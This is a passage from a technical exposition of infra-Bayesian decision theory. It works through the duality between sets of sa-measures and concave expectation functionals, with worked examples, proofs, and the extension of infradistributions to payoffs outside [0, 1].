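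By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, a convex function φ that is finite somewhere and never −∞ equals its biconjugate φ** exactly when it is lower semicontinuous, meaning that the region on or above its graph is closed. We apply this to h′ and flip the result back. If h is concave, finite somewhere and never +∞, then it is the infimum of the affine functions on or above it exactly when it is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the region on or below its graph is closed. When a sequence of payoff functions converges, the value of an upper semicontinuous functional can jump up at the limit but cannot drop.

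The proof at a payoff function f₀ uses Hahn–Banach separation again, this time in the space of pairs of a payoff function and a value. For any number γ larger than h(f₀), we want an affine function that lies on or above h everywhere but is below γ at f₀.

Consider all points (f, t) with t ≤ h(f), which form the region on or below the graph. Concavity makes this region convex, and upper semicontinuity makes it closed. The point (f₀, γ) lies outside it, so a hyperplane separates the two. A continuous linear functional on pairs (f, t) has the form n(f) + βt, where n is a signed measure and β is a number. This is the signed version of the Riesz–Markov–Kakutani theorem. So for some number α,

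n(f) + βt ≤ α for every (f, t) in the region, and n(f₀) + βγ > α.

Since the point (f₀, h(f₀)) belongs to the region, n(f₀) + βh(f₀) ≤ α < n(f₀) + βγ. Hence β(γ − h(f₀)) > 0, and β must be positive because γ > h(f₀). Geometrically, this means the separating hyperplane is not vertical, so it is the graph of an affine function.

Now set t = h(f) and divide by β. For every payoff function f,

h(f) ≤ α/β − n(f)/β,

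and at f₀ the right-hand side is less than γ. The pair (−n/β, α/β) therefore belongs to the recovered set and has a value below γ at f₀. Since γ can be as close to h(f₀) as we like, the infimum over the set is h(f₀).

Concavity and upper semicontinuity are both necessary. The function t² from the single-outcome example is continuous but not concave, and its recovered functional is t. The functional h defined by h(0) = 0 and h(t) = (1 + t)/2 for every t above 0 is concave, monotone and normalised, but not upper semicontinuous. Any line on or above h has an offset of at least 1/2, because h(t) approaches 1/2 as t falls to 0. The recovered functional therefore has the value 1/2 at t = 0, where h is 0. Theorem 5 excludes this case by requiring uniform continuity, which implies upper semicontinuity.

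The proof doesn't use monotonicity, normalisation or a limit on how steep h can be. For example, h(t) = t − t² is neither monotone nor normalised, since it rises to 1/4 and falls back to 0 at t = 1, but it is still the infimum of the lines above it. One of these lines, 1 − t, touches the curve at t = 1. It corresponds to the pair (−1, 1), an sa-measure with negative weight that is a minimal point of the recovered set. So the set is closed, convex and upper-complete, but it isn't an infradistribution set.

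Without the extra conditions in Appel and Kosoy's theorem, the correspondence is between nonempty, closed, convex and upper-complete sets of sa-measures and concave, upper semicontinuous functionals with finite nonnegative values. Such a functional h gives the set of all M with M(f) ≥ h(f) for every f. This set is closed, convex and upper-complete because taking limits, mixing and adding an sa-measure all preserve each inequality. Every M in it is an sa-measure because h(f) is never negative. Conversely, the expectation functional of such a set is concave and upper semicontinuous because it is an infimum of continuous affine functions. Each extra condition then restricts the sets and the functionals correspondingly.

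The Fenchel–Moreau theorem guarantees only an infimum, which no single pair need attain. The functional h(t) = √t on a single outcome is concave, monotone, normalised and uniformly continuous, so it is an infradistribution. For a slope s of at least 1/2, the lowest line on or above the curve is st + 1/(4s). As s grows, the line's value at t = 0 approaches h(0) = 0, but no line on or above the curve passes through the origin, because the curve is vertical there. This infradistribution isn't bounded, because its minimal points have arbitrarily large scales.

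### Why the functional is −∞ outside [0, 1]

Convex conjugates and the Fenchel–Moreau theorem apply to functions defined on a whole vector space. The payoff functions don't form a vector space, because doubling one can take its values above 1. They are only part of the space of all continuous real-valued functions on X, so Theorem 5 requires h to be defined on all of that space.

The formula for c(m) takes the supremum of h(f) − m(f), and a value of −∞ can never raise a supremum. Setting h(f) = −∞ for the disallowed functions therefore makes the least offsets depend only on payoff functions with values in [0, 1]. The functional h remains concave, since the inequality for a mixture holds automatically when one of the mixed functions has the value −∞. It also remains upper semicontinuous, because a limit of functions with values in [0, 1] also has values in [0, 1].

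The upper-complete set gives these functions the value −∞ too. Suppose f(x) is larger than 1 at some outcome x. Adding k times the sa-measure (−δₓ, 1) to a pair M in H gives another pair in H, and its value at f is

M(f) + k(1 − f(x)).

The value falls without limit as k grows. In the example, P plus k times ((−1, 0), 1) has the value 1 − k at the function (2, 0). If f(x) is negative instead, adding k times (δₓ, 0) has the same effect.

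The −∞ only marks the limits of the payoff scale, not how bad a payoff of 2 would be for the agent. An agent with payoffs beyond those limits has to rescale them before using the functional.

### Best-case beliefs

An optimistic agent judges each option by its best case. Appel and Kosoy call the corresponding beliefs ultradistributions. The two discuss these only briefly because they expect the results to be easy to adapt from the closely parallel theory of infradistributions.

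For a set B of pairs, the best-case expectation of f is the supremum of m(f) + b over B. A supremum of affine functions is convex, so the functional is now a valley where the worst-case functional was a roof. Its pairs correspond to affine functions on or below it. If g is the best-case functional, the recovered set is

{ (m, b) : m(f) + b ≤ g(f) for every payoff function f }.

This condition is equivalent to b ≤ −g*(m), with g set to +∞ outside [0, 1]. Since g is already convex, we can take its conjugate without first rotating its graph by 180°. The set is complete downwards because subtracting an sa-measure from a pair cannot raise any best-case expectation. The Fenchel–Moreau theorem applies as before, under the hypotheses that g is convex and lower semicontinuous.

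For any infradistribution h with payoffs in [0, 1], the functional g(f) = 1 − h(1 − f) is convex, monotone and normalised. The function 1 − f measures how far each payoff falls short of 1, so subtracting its worst-case value from 1 gives the best-case value of f. Each pair (m, b) in the set for h, where m has scale λ, becomes the pair (m, 1 − λ − b) in the set for g.

In the example, P stays as it is, and Q = ((3/4, 0), 1/4) becomes ((3/4, 0), 0). The mirror image is

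g(f) = max( (f(x) + f(y))/2 , 3f(x)/4 ).

Q's offset came from the outcome z, which would have paid 1. In the mirror image, z would have paid 0, so the offset disappears. The bet on y is then worth 1/2 and the bet on x is worth 3/4. A mixture of half of each bet is worth 1/2, which is less than their average of 5/8. Hedging therefore lowers the value for the optimist, whereas the same mixture was worth more than the average to the cautious agent, who uses worst-case expectations.

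## Which condition on the set matches which property of the functional?

The table pairs conditions on an infradistribution set H with the matching properties of its functional h, and for each condition gives an example where it fails. Most of the examples again use a space with a single outcome, where each pair (s, b) is the line sc + b over payoffs c from 0 to 1.

| Condition on H | Property of h | Example without it |
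|---|---|---|
| Convex | None, since h is concave for every set | {(2, 0), (0, 1)}, with h(c) = min(2c, 1) |
| Upper-complete | h is −∞ outside [0, 1] | The same set, which gives c = 2 the value 1 |
| No negative weight in any minimal point | Monotone | min(3c, 3/2 − c/2) |
| Scale at most L at every minimal point | Lipschitz with constant L | √c |
| Weakly bounded minimal points | Uniformly continuous | inf of n·f(1/n) over n, on the outcomes 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... and 0 |
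| Infimum of b is 0, minimum of λ + b is 1 | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 | c/2 + 1/4 |

We have already seen why upper completion makes h fall to −∞ outside [0, 1].

### Convexity

Appel and Kosoy describe the concavity of h as coming from the convexity of H, but h is concave whether or not the set is convex. For any pair M in the set,

M(pf + (1 − p)f′) = p·M(f) + (1 − p)·M(f′) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(f′).

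Taking the infimum of the left side over all pairs gives the concavity inequality. The argument mixes payoff functions and never mixes pairs.

Adding mixtures to {(2, 0), (0, 1)} leaves h unchanged, as it did with P and Q, so we cannot tell from h whether the original set contained a mixture such as the halfway line c + 1/2.

The lost information can be about something real. Suppose the agent with the urn of 100 balls learns that the number of red balls is either 0 or 25. For a bet on one draw, the expected payoff is a linear function of the number of red balls, so its minimum over the range from 0 to 25 is always at one of the endpoints. The agent's functional is therefore the same as when it knew only that at most 25 balls were red, although it has since ruled out every number from 1 to 24.

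How much is lost depends on which outcomes the payoff functions can distinguish. Let an outcome now be the colours of two draws, with the first ball put back before the second draw. A ticket pays 7/8 if both balls are red, 1/8 if both are black, and nothing if they differ. Its expected payoff is exactly 1/8 with either 0 or 25 red balls, but about 0.109 with 12. The two beliefs now have different functionals, because the distribution for 12 red balls isn't a mixture of the distributions for 0 and 25.

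### Negative weight and monotonicity

If no minimal point has negative weight, raising a payoff function from f′ to f cannot lower the value of any minimal point. Since h is the infimum over the minimal points, h(f) is at least h(f′). The condition can apply only to minimal points, because upper completion always puts pairs with negative weight into H.

For the other direction, suppose h is monotone and M = (m, b) is a pair in H whose measure has total negative weight N > 0. We want to show that M is not minimal. Write m = m⁺ − m⁻, where the non-negative measures m⁺ and m⁻ are the positive and negative parts of m. The pair (m⁺, b − N) lies below M, because subtracting it from M leaves (−m⁻, N), which is a nonzero sa-measure. It remains to show that (m⁺, b − N) is also in H.

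Its value at f is the value that M would give if we raised the payoff to 1 wherever m is negative and left it alone elsewhere. Raising payoffs cannot lower h, so h(f) should be no more than that value. The raised function may not be continuous, but the earlier argument about sa-measures gives, for any ε > 0, a continuous payoff function g with m(g) < −N + ε. The larger of f and g at each outcome is again a continuous payoff function, and

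h(f) ≤ h(max(f, g)) ≤ m(max(f, g)) + b ≤ m⁺(f) + m(g) + b < m⁺(f) + b − N + ε.

The first step uses monotonicity, and the second uses the fact that M is in H. The third holds because max(f, g) is at most f + g where m is positive and at least g where m is negative. Since ε can be as small as we like, (m⁺, b − N) belongs to H, and M is not minimal.

The functional min(3c, 3/2 − c/2) is concave and normalised. It rises from 0 to 9/7 at c = 3/7 and then falls to 1 at c = 1, so an agent with this functional would prefer a certain payoff of 3/7 to a certain payoff of 1, and would value the 3/7 at more than the highest possible payoff. A monotone, normalised functional can't exceed the highest payoff, since all its values lie between h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. The falling part of the graph comes from the pair (−1/2, 3/2), which is minimal because its line touches the graph at values of c strictly between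 0 and 1. Replacing this pair as in the proof gives (0, 1), whose line is horizontal at height 1. That line passes below the peak of the graph, so (0, 1) isn't in the set.

### Bounded scale and Lipschitz continuity

Suppose every minimal point has scale at most L. If two payoff functions differ by at most d everywhere, their values under a minimal point differ by at most L·d, because the offset cancels and the measure has total weight at most L. This bound is preserved when we take the infimum over minimal points, so h is Lipschitz with constant L.

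Conversely, if a monotone functional has Lipschitz constant L, then no minimal point of H has scale above L. This takes more work to prove, because H always contains pairs of arbitrarily large scale. For example, if h(c) = c, the line 5c lies on or above h for every payoff from 0 to 1, so (5, 0) is in H. It isn't minimal, because it lies above (1, 0). In general, we have to show that for every pair in H with scale above L, there is a pair in H below it with smaller scale.

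Let M be any pair in H. Extend h from the payoff functions to all continuous functions g on X by

ĥ(g) = sup { h(f) − L·d(f, g) : f a payoff function },

where d(f, g) is the largest difference between f and g at any outcome. The extension agrees with h on the payoff functions, since h itself never changes faster than L. It is concave, and it is Lipschitz with constant L on the whole space.

The points strictly below the graph of ĥ form an open convex region. The points over the payoff functions that lie on or above the plane of M form another convex region. The two regions don't meet, because ĥ lies on or below the plane of M at every payoff function. By Hahn–Banach, a hyperplane separates them. The first region extends below every continuous function, so the hyperplane can't be vertical. It is therefore the graph of an affine function ψ that is at least ĥ everywhere and at most M(f) at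 every payoff function f.

If ψ fell faster than L in some direction, it would eventually drop below ĥ. An affine function rises in one direction as fast as it falls in the opposite one, so ψ can't rise faster than L either. Therefore ψ comes from a pair M′ whose positive and negative weights add up to at most L. This M′ belongs to H because ψ lies on or above h, and M lies above or equals M′ because M − M′ is non-negative on every payoff function. If M is minimal, then M = M′, so its scale is at most L.

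The two directions together show that the smallest Lipschitz constant of h equals the least upper bound on the scales of the minimal points. For the infradistribution built from P and Q, both are 1.

Appel and Kosoy's own proof of the converse starts from a payoff function at which the plane of the minimal point touches the graph of h. Their reason is that otherwise one could lower the plane until it did touch. On a finite space this works, but on an infinite space the plane of a minimal point may approach the graph without reaching it. Let μ be the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and let n be the earlier signed measure with weight −1/2 on the left half and +1/2 on the right. Consider the pairs

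(μ + sn, s²), with s from −1/4 to 1/4.

For a payoff function f, the worst pair is the one with s = −n(f)/2. Since f is continuous, n(f) is strictly greater than −1/2, so the pair with s = 1/4 is never the worst. That pair is still minimal, because subtracting the pair for a smaller s leaves an offset of (1/4 − s)(1/4 + s), which is less than the remaining negative weight of (1/4 − s)/2. The step therefore fails as stated, but the theorem holds because the argument with ĥ doesn't need a point of contact.

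### When the scale has no bound

The minimal points of the unbounded infradistribution √c, introduced earlier, are the pairs (λ, 1/(4λ)) with λ ≥ 1/2. The line for each pair touches the curve at c = 1/(4λ²), so the smaller the payoff c, the larger the scale λ of its worst case.

This functional isn't Lipschitz. Raising a guaranteed payoff from 0 to 1/10,000 raises its value from 0 to 1/100, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit for smaller payoffs. The functional is still uniformly continuous, because |√c − √c′| ≤ √|c − c′|, so changing the payoff by less than ε² changes the value by less than ε.

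Appel and Kosoy define "weakly bounded minimal points" as a condition on the functional, so this row of the table is true by definition. When they introduced the condition, they had not worked out what it meant for the minimal points. We can restate it as a condition on the set H: for every ε > 0 there is a single bound L such that, for every payoff function, some a-measure in H with scale at most L has a value within ε of the worst case.

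If such bounds exist, then h is a uniform limit of Lipschitz functionals, so it is uniformly continuous. Conversely, suppose h is monotone, normalised and uniformly continuous, and choose δ so that changing f by at most δ changes h(f) by at most ε. Define ĥ as before, with L = 1/δ. In the supremum defining ĥ(g), a payoff function more than δ away from g contributes less than 0, because h is at most 1 and the term subtracted is more than 1. A payoff function within δ of g contributes at most h(g) + ε. So ĥ lies between h and h + ε on the payoff functions. The affine functions that touch ĥ from above have total weight at most L, and they all belong to H. If any of them has negative weight, the replacement from the monotonicity proof removes the negative weight without raising the value or the total weight.

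For √c, the bound is L = 1/(4ε). Leaving out all minimal points with scale above L raises the value most at c = 0, where it becomes 1/(4L).

With finitely many outcomes, uniform continuity follows from concavity and upper semicontinuity. The payoff functions form a cube, and a concave, upper semicontinuous function on a cube is continuous. An example that fails the condition therefore needs infinitely many outcomes. Let X consist of the points 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, together with their limit 0, and let

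h(f) = inf { n·f(1/n) : n = 1, 2, 3, ... }.

This functional is the worst case over the pairs that put weight n on the point 1/n, with offset 0. It is concave, monotone, upper semicontinuous and normalised. The payoff function f(x) = x has n·f(1/n) = 1 for every n, so the functional's value at f is 1. Setting the payoff at the outcome 1/1000 to 0 changes f by only 1/1000 but lowers the functional's value from 1 to 0.

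Appel and Kosoy at first accepted √c as an infradistribution because the space of Lipschitz functionals isn't complete under their distance, which is the largest difference between two infradistributions' expectations of any payoff function. The functional min(nc, √c) has Lipschitz constant n and never differs from √c by more than 1/(4n), so as n grows these functionals converge to √c, which isn't Lipschitz. Uniform limits preserve uniform continuity, so the larger space of uniformly continuous functionals contains all its limits.

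Mixtures raise the same problem. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to a countable list of infradistributions, such as a prior over hypotheses, and values each payoff at the average of their expectations. Let the i-th expectation be min(4^i·c, 1), with probability 1/2^i, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each expectation is Lipschitz, but their slopes at 0 average to 2 + 4 + 8 + ..., which is infinite, so the mixture is not Lipschitz. It is still uniformly continuous. To keep a mixture Lipschitz, Appel and Kosoy require the average of the Lipschitz constants to be finite.

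They recommend the stronger condition mainly for convenience. It puts all the minimal points into one compact set, which makes many of their proofs work and keeps the set closed after an update.

### Normalisation and how to restore it

The value of a pair at the constant 0 is its offset b, and the value of an a-measure at the constant 1 is λ + b. So h(0) = 0 means that H contains pairs with offsets arbitrarily close to 0, and h(1) = 1 means that the smallest λ + b among the minimal points is 1. Some minimal point always attains the minimum of λ + b, because bounding λ + b bounds both the scale and the offset, which confines the pairs to a compact set. A small offset doesn't bound the scale, so √c can have h(0) = 0 even though its set contains no pair with offset 0.

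The functional c/2 + 1/4 has the value 1/4 at 0 and 3/4 at 1. Appel and Kosoy normalise a set by sending each of its pairs to

(m, b − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)),

which turns the functional into (h(f) − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)). In this example the pair (1/2, 1/4) becomes (1, 0), and the functional becomes c. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number doesn't change which of two payoff functions has the higher value, so the agent's choices stay the same. Economists rescale utility functions in the same way.

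Updating is what makes this step necessary. P and Q came from an update in which the ruled-out outcome z would have paid 1, and their functional is already normalised. If z would have paid 0 instead, the missing quarter of the second candidate adds nothing to the offset, and the update leaves

((1/2, 1/2), 0) and ((3/4, 0), 0).

h(0) is still 0, but h(1) is 3/4. Dividing by 3/4 gives the pairs ((2/3, 2/3), 0) and ((1, 0), 0). The first has scale 4/3, so renormalising can produce measures with more total weight than a probability distribution.

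The divisor h(1) − h(0) plays the role of the probability of the observation. It equals that probability for an agent with a single distribution, but for a set of distributions it also depends on the value the ruled-out outcome would have had. In the example, the observation "not z" has probability 1 under one candidate and 3/4 under the other, and the divisor is 1 if z would have had value 1 and 3/4 if z would have had value 0.

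Renormalising fails if h(1) = h(0), which by Appel and Kosoy's Proposition 6 happens exactly when the only minimal point is a pair (0, b), whose measure is zero. Some minimal point has the smallest λ + b, which equals h(1). Its offset is at least h(0), so if h(0) = h(1), its scale must be 0 and its offset must be h(0). Any other minimal point would also have an offset of at least h(0), so it would lie above (0, h(0)) and not be minimal. Conversely, if (0, b) is the only minimal point, h has the value b everywhere, and the agent has no reason to prefer any payoff to any other.

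A Bayesian agent has this problem when it conditions on an event of probability 0. An infra-Bayesian agent can have it even if some of its candidates gave the event probability 1. For example, we can add a third candidate that gives z probability 1. If z would have paid 0, then learning that z did not happen turns this candidate into ((0, 0), 0), which has the value 0 for every payoff function. Since no value can be lower, h is 0 everywhere, even though the candidate behind P had given the observation probability 1. If z would have paid 1, the third candidate becomes ((0, 0), 1). Its value is never lower than P's, so the update succeeds.

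Appel and Kosoy argue that an agent that doesn't care about the ruled-out outcomes should value them at 1, not 0. With a value of 1, the worst case tends to come from candidates that assigned the observation a high probability, rather than from those that assigned it a low probability, as tends to happen with 0.

Renormalising also relies on the condition that minimal points have no negative weight. The pair (−1/2, 1/2) on a single outcome gives h(c) = (1 − c)/2, so h(1) − h(0) is −1/2. Dividing by this would reverse the agent's preferences.

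### Payoffs of any size

In December 2020 Appel and Kosoy redefined infradistributions as functionals on all bounded continuous functions, including those with values outside [0, 1]. They required h to be Lipschitz and, on noncompact spaces, to have compact almost-support, meaning that payoffs outside some compact set hardly matter.

For these functionals, increasing the offset is the only addition to a pair that can never lower an expectation. Every pair in H is therefore an a-measure, and a pair (m, b) is minimal when H contains no pair with the same m and a smaller b. Several other properties of h match simple conditions on the minimal points. In the table, a ≥ 0 and c is any real number.

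| Name | Property of h | Minimal points |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) | b = 0 |
| 1-Lipschitz | h changes by at most the largest change in f | λ ≤ 1 |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) | λ + b = 1 |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f) | λ = 1 |
| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) | λ = 1 and b = 0 |
| Sharp | h(f) = minimum of f over a compact set C | All probability distributions on C, with b = 0 |

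The homogeneous row has a short proof. If every minimal point has offset 0, then h(af) is the infimum of m(af) = a·m(f) over the minimal points, which is a·h(f). For the converse, suppose h is homogeneous and (m, b) is in H. For every function f and every a > 0,

a·m(f) + b ≥ h(af) = a·h(f).

Dividing by a gives m(f) + b/a ≥ h(f), and letting a go to infinity gives m(f) ≥ h(f). So (m, 0) is also in H, and (m, b) is minimal only if b = 0.

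P and Q both have λ + b = 1, so the functional h(f) = min(P(f), Q(f)), extended to all payoffs, is cohomogeneous. Updating with z worth 0 gave a homogeneous functional instead. In general, updating preserves homogeneity if the ruled-out outcomes are worth 0, and cohomogeneity if they are worth 1.

Appel and Kosoy read a scale below 1 as some chance that the agent never faces the decision. They see no such reading for a scale above 1, like the 4/3 in the earlier example. The C-additive row depends on allowing payoffs of every size. If payoffs are restricted to [0, 1], P and Q together give every constant c the value c, although Q has scale 3/4.

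Any two of b = 0, λ = 1 and λ + b = 1 imply the third, so a functional with two of the corresponding properties is crisp. A crisp infradistribution is a credal set written as a functional. The belief that at most 25 of the 100 balls are red is crisp but not sharp, because it excludes some distributions on red and black. An agent that knew nothing about the number of red balls would have a sharp belief and value each bet at its lowest payoff.

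## What changes when functions may take values outside [0,1]?

Until December 2020, Appel and Kosoy took expectations only of functions with values between 0 and 1. They then switched to all bounded continuous functions. If X is compact, every continuous function on it is bounded, so the new class is all continuous functions from X to the real numbers. The formulas that connect the set to the functional stay the same, but the canonical set becomes much smaller.

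Adding S to a member of a set never lowers an expectation, whatever the set, if and only if S(f) ≥ 0 for every function f in the class. The class of functions therefore determines the cone we use for upper completion. Enlarging the class shrinks the cone, because S(f) ≥ 0 must hold for more functions.

| Functions allowed | Cone for upper completion |
|---|---|
| Values in [0, 1] | All sa-measures |
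| Values of at least 0 | All a-measures |
| All bounded functions | Pairs (0, b) with b ≥ 0 |

We have already derived the first row. For the second, suppose S = (m, b) has a nonnegative value at every nonnegative function. Its value at the constant 0 is b, so b ≥ 0. If f is nonnegative, so is nf for every positive integer n, and therefore n·m(f) + b ≥ 0. Dividing by n and letting n → ∞ gives m(f) ≥ 0, so m is nonnegative and S is an a-measure. Conversely, every a-measure has a nonnegative value at every nonnegative function. For the third row, the same argument applies to both f and −f, so m(f) = 0 for every f and m is the zero measure.

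On the two-point space, four pairs generated the sa-measures. Two of them, ((−1, 0), 1) and ((0, −1), 1), replace weight with a constant. The first has the value 1 − f(x), which is negative when f(x) is greater than 1, and the second behaves the same way at the other point. The remaining two, ((1, 0), 0) and ((0, 1), 0), add weight to a point, and their values are negative when f is negative there. Allowing values above 1 therefore removes the first two pairs from the cone, and allowing values below 0 removes the other two. If f can take any real value, adding a nonnegative constant is the only change whose value is never negative.

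### Larger payoffs tell more sets apart

Adding R = ((0, 1/2), 1/2) to P and Q changed no expectation when payoffs were between 0 and 1. At the payoffs (3, 1), the values of P, Q and R are 2, 5/2 and 1. Adding R therefore lowers the worst case from 2 to 1, so {P, Q} and {P, Q, R} are different beliefs when payoffs may lie outside [0, 1].

R has a guaranteed value of 1/2 where P puts weight 1/2 on x, so R is worse for the agent than P only if a function can take a value greater than 1 at x.

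A larger offset wouldn't make R redundant. With an offset of 100, R's value at (300, 0) is 100, while P's is 150 and Q's is higher. Because R puts no weight on x, a large enough payoff at x makes R the worst case whatever its offset.

The general proof that two different canonical sets have different expectations also uses such large payoffs. For payoffs in [0, 1], Hahn–Banach gave a positive functional, and Theorem 1 turned it into a multiple of an expectation. With a larger class of functions, the positive functional may not depend on the offset b. For example, the weight at x doesn't depend on b, and it isn't a multiple of m(f) + b for any f.

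*The missing step.* *LBIT Proofs 1*, which proves the duality for all bounded functions, leaves this part of the argument to the reader. Suppose the functional that sends (m, b) to m(g) has a strictly lower value at M₀ than its infimum over a set B of a-measures. Add ε times the offset to it. The infimum over B cannot fall, because the offsets in B are at least 0, and if ε is small enough the value at M₀ is still below it. The new functional is

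m(g) + εb = ε·(m(g/ε) + b),

so it is ε times the expectation of the function g/ε. This function separates M₀ from B, though its values may be very large.

### No signed measures, and easier minimal points

The 2020 definition needed a condition to keep negative weight out of the minimal points, and upper completion still put signed measures into every infradistribution set. With all bounded functions, monotonicity keeps them out of the set altogether. Suppose (m, b) lies on or above a monotone functional h everywhere, and m(f) < 0 for some nonnegative function f. *LBIT Proofs 1* compares the two along f, 2f, 3f and so on. The values of h never decrease along this sequence, but the values of the pair are

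b + m(f), b + 2m(f), b + 3m(f), ...

which fall without limit. The pair eventually drops below h, which is a contradiction. If payoffs cannot exceed 1, the sequence may end before this happens. For example, P plus ((−1, 0), 1) is ((−1/2, 1/2), 1), which belongs to the old set for P and Q. At (3, 0) it has the value −1/2, while h is 3/2, so it isn't in the new one.

A similar argument limits the scale. If h has Lipschitz constant L, then lowering every payoff by t lowers h by at most Lt. The value of a pair with scale λ > L falls by λt, so it ends up below h when t is large. Every pair in the set therefore has scale at most L. For payoffs in [0, 1], this bound holds only for the minimal points.

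Minimal points are now easy to find. We can subtract only a constant, so we lower the offset of a pair until going any lower would take it out of the set. Appel and Kosoy earlier used Zorn's lemma for this step. Each measure m has at most one minimal point, (m, c(m)), where c(m) is now the supremum of h(f) − m(f) over all continuous functions f. It is also easier to show that the upper completion of a closed set is closed, because we only have to bound the offsets.

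For the P, Q functional, c(m) is finite for every choice of weights when functions are restricted to [0,1]. Once functions may take values outside [0,1], c(m) is finite only for mixtures of the weights of P and Q. At a fraction p of the way from P to Q, the weights are (1/2 + p/4, 1/2 − p/2) and the least offset is p/4. For other weights, such as R's (0, 1/2), no offset is large enough. In the three-dimensional picture with coordinates (m₁, m₂, offset), the five-faced solid region becomes a vertical wall standing on the edge from P to Q.

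The infimum over the set is now always a minimum. *LBIT Proofs 1* notes that Hahn–Banach gives a hyperplane touching the graph of h at any chosen function, and that this hyperplane corresponds to a minimal point. For √c on [0, 1], the infimum at c = 0 was not attained because the graph is vertical at that endpoint. A Lipschitz functional on the whole space has no endpoints or vertical parts, so this problem cannot occur. A normalised set therefore always contains a pair with offset exactly 0, and Appel and Kosoy could include this condition in their new definition.

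The converse is still false, because a minimal point's hyperplane need not touch the graph. On a single outcome, let h(c) = 2c/(1 + c) for c ≥ 0 and h(c) = 2c for c < 0. This functional is concave, monotone, normalised and Lipschitz. Its values approach 2 as c grows but never reach it, so the lowest horizontal line that lies above the graph is at height 2 and does not touch it.

### Some properties become stronger

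The P, Q functional has h(c) = c for every constant c in [0, 1], which suggests that adding a constant to the payoffs adds the same constant to the value. It doesn't:

h(0, 1/2) = 1/4 and h(1/2, 1) = 5/8.

Adding 1/2 to both payoffs raised the value by only 3/8 because Q, whose scale is 3/4, is the worst case at (1/2, 1). This effect can't be seen at constants between 0 and 1, since P has the lowest value at all of them. At the constant 2, P gives 2 and Q gives 7/4, so h(2) = 7/4.

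Once every constant is allowed, h(c) = c for all c does imply C-additivity. A pair with scale λ and offset b that lies on or above h has λc + b ≥ c, or

(λ − 1)c + b ≥ 0 for every real number c.

This would fail for large negative c if λ were above 1, and for large positive c if λ were below 1. So every pair has scale 1, and adding a constant to f adds that constant to the value of every pair. On [0, 1] the same inequality reduces to b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1, which Q satisfies.

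This requires both large positive and large negative constants. The functional h(f) = min(f(x), 2f(y)) satisfies h(c) = c for every c ≥ 0. But its value is 0 when (f(x), f(y)) = (1, 0) and 2 when (f(x), f(y)) = (2, 1), so adding 1 to the payoffs raises the value by 2. Testing the constant −1 reveals the problem, because h(−1) = −2.

The difference matters when an agent chains beliefs, with the outcome of each stage selecting the infradistribution for the next. *Proofs Theorem 1*, a later set of proofs about such chains, requires h(c) ≥ c for constants in both classes of functions, but h(1) = 1 only for the [0, 1] class. When the class contains all bounded functions, the first requirement forces every pair to have scale 1, by the argument above. When payoffs are limited to [0, 1], that requirement is weaker, and the P, Q functional meets it. However, the value at one stage becomes a payoff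 at the stage before, so in this class it must not exceed 1, which h(1) = 1 and monotonicity together guarantee.

### Which functionals can be extended?

Some infradistributions on [0, 1] have no counterpart on the larger class. Suppose g is a concave functional on a single outcome that equals √c for c between 0 and 1. For any t > 0 and any such c > 0, the payoff 0 is a mixture of −t and c, with weights c/(c + t) and t/(c + t). Concavity then gives

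0 = g(0) ≥ (c·g(−t) + t√c)/(c + t), so g(−t) ≤ −t/√c.

The right-hand side decreases without bound as c approaches 0, so g(−t) cannot be finite. In terms of pairs, the minimal points of √c have arbitrarily steep slopes, so the values of the corresponding lines at any negative payoff have no lower bound.

A functional can also be finite, monotone and concave on the whole line and still fail to be an infradistribution on the larger class. One such functional is

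h(c) = (1 − e^(−c))/(1 − e^(−1)),

which is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. Its slope grows without limit as c falls, so it isn't Lipschitz. Restricted to [0, 1], its slope is never more than about 1.58, so there it is a bounded infradistribution. To extend that infradistribution we have to use a different formula below 0, for example the straight line with slope 1.58 that continues the graph from 0.

For payoffs in [0, 1], Appel and Kosoy could require h to be Lipschitz or only uniformly continuous. On the whole space of functions, the two conditions are equivalent for a concave functional. If h is uniformly continuous, there is a δ > 0 such that changing the function by less than δ changes h by less than 1, so h can fall by at most roughly d/δ over a distance d. If h fell at a rate greater than 1/δ between two functions, concavity would make it keep falling at least as fast further along the same line,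 and over a long enough distance the total fall would exceed this bound. Unbounded infradistributions such as √c are therefore no longer possible.

On the larger class of functions, an infinite mixture therefore exists only if the average of the Lipschitz constants is finite, a condition that was merely convenient for functions with values in [0,1]. In the earlier mixture of the expectations min(4^i·c, 1) with probabilities 1/2^i, the i-th expectation at c = −1 is −4^i, so the average is −(2 + 4 + 8 + ...) = −∞.

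The distance between beliefs also needs a new definition. The largest difference between their expectations is now infinite for most pairs of beliefs. For example, P and Q differ by (c − 1)/4 at the constant function c, which grows without bound as c increases. Appel and Kosoy instead divided the difference at each function f by the largest of 1, the size of f and the Lipschitz constant of f.

### The highest extension

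A functional on [0, 1] usually has many extensions. For the exponential functional above, the value of a payoff of 3 could be as low as 1, if the graph stays flat after c = 1, or as high as about 2.16, if the graph continues in a straight line with the slope it has there. It cannot be higher, because a concave graph never gets steeper as c increases. An agent that will never see a payoff above 1 has no reason to choose one extension over another.

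Appel and Kosoy picked out the maximal extension, the highest functional on all bounded functions that agrees with h on functions with values in [0, 1] and is still an infradistribution. It is the infimum of all hyperplanes that touch the graph of h at a function with values strictly between 0 and 1, with each hyperplane extended over the whole space.

No concave extension of h can exceed the infimum of these hyperplanes. Let g be a concave extension of h, and let A be one of the hyperplanes, touching the graph at f₀. Small changes to f₀ in any direction keep its values between 0 and 1, so near f₀, g equals h and lies on or below A. The difference g − A is therefore a concave function with a local maximum of 0 at f₀. Any local maximum of a concave function is global, so g lies on or below A everywhere. If h is Lipschitz with constant L, the hyperplanes have scales of at most L, and their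 infimum is finite and Lipschitz with the same constant.

Extending by −∞, as in the 2020 theorem, keeps every pair that lies on or above h for payoffs in [0, 1], including the signed ones. At the other extreme, the maximal extension keeps only the pairs needed to reproduce h on [0, 1]. For the P, Q functional these are P and Q, so the maximal extension is the minimum of P and Q at every function. It leaves out R because R's plane touches the old graph only where f(x) = 1.

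If we first take the minimum of two functionals and then extend it, we may get a different result from extending both first. Let

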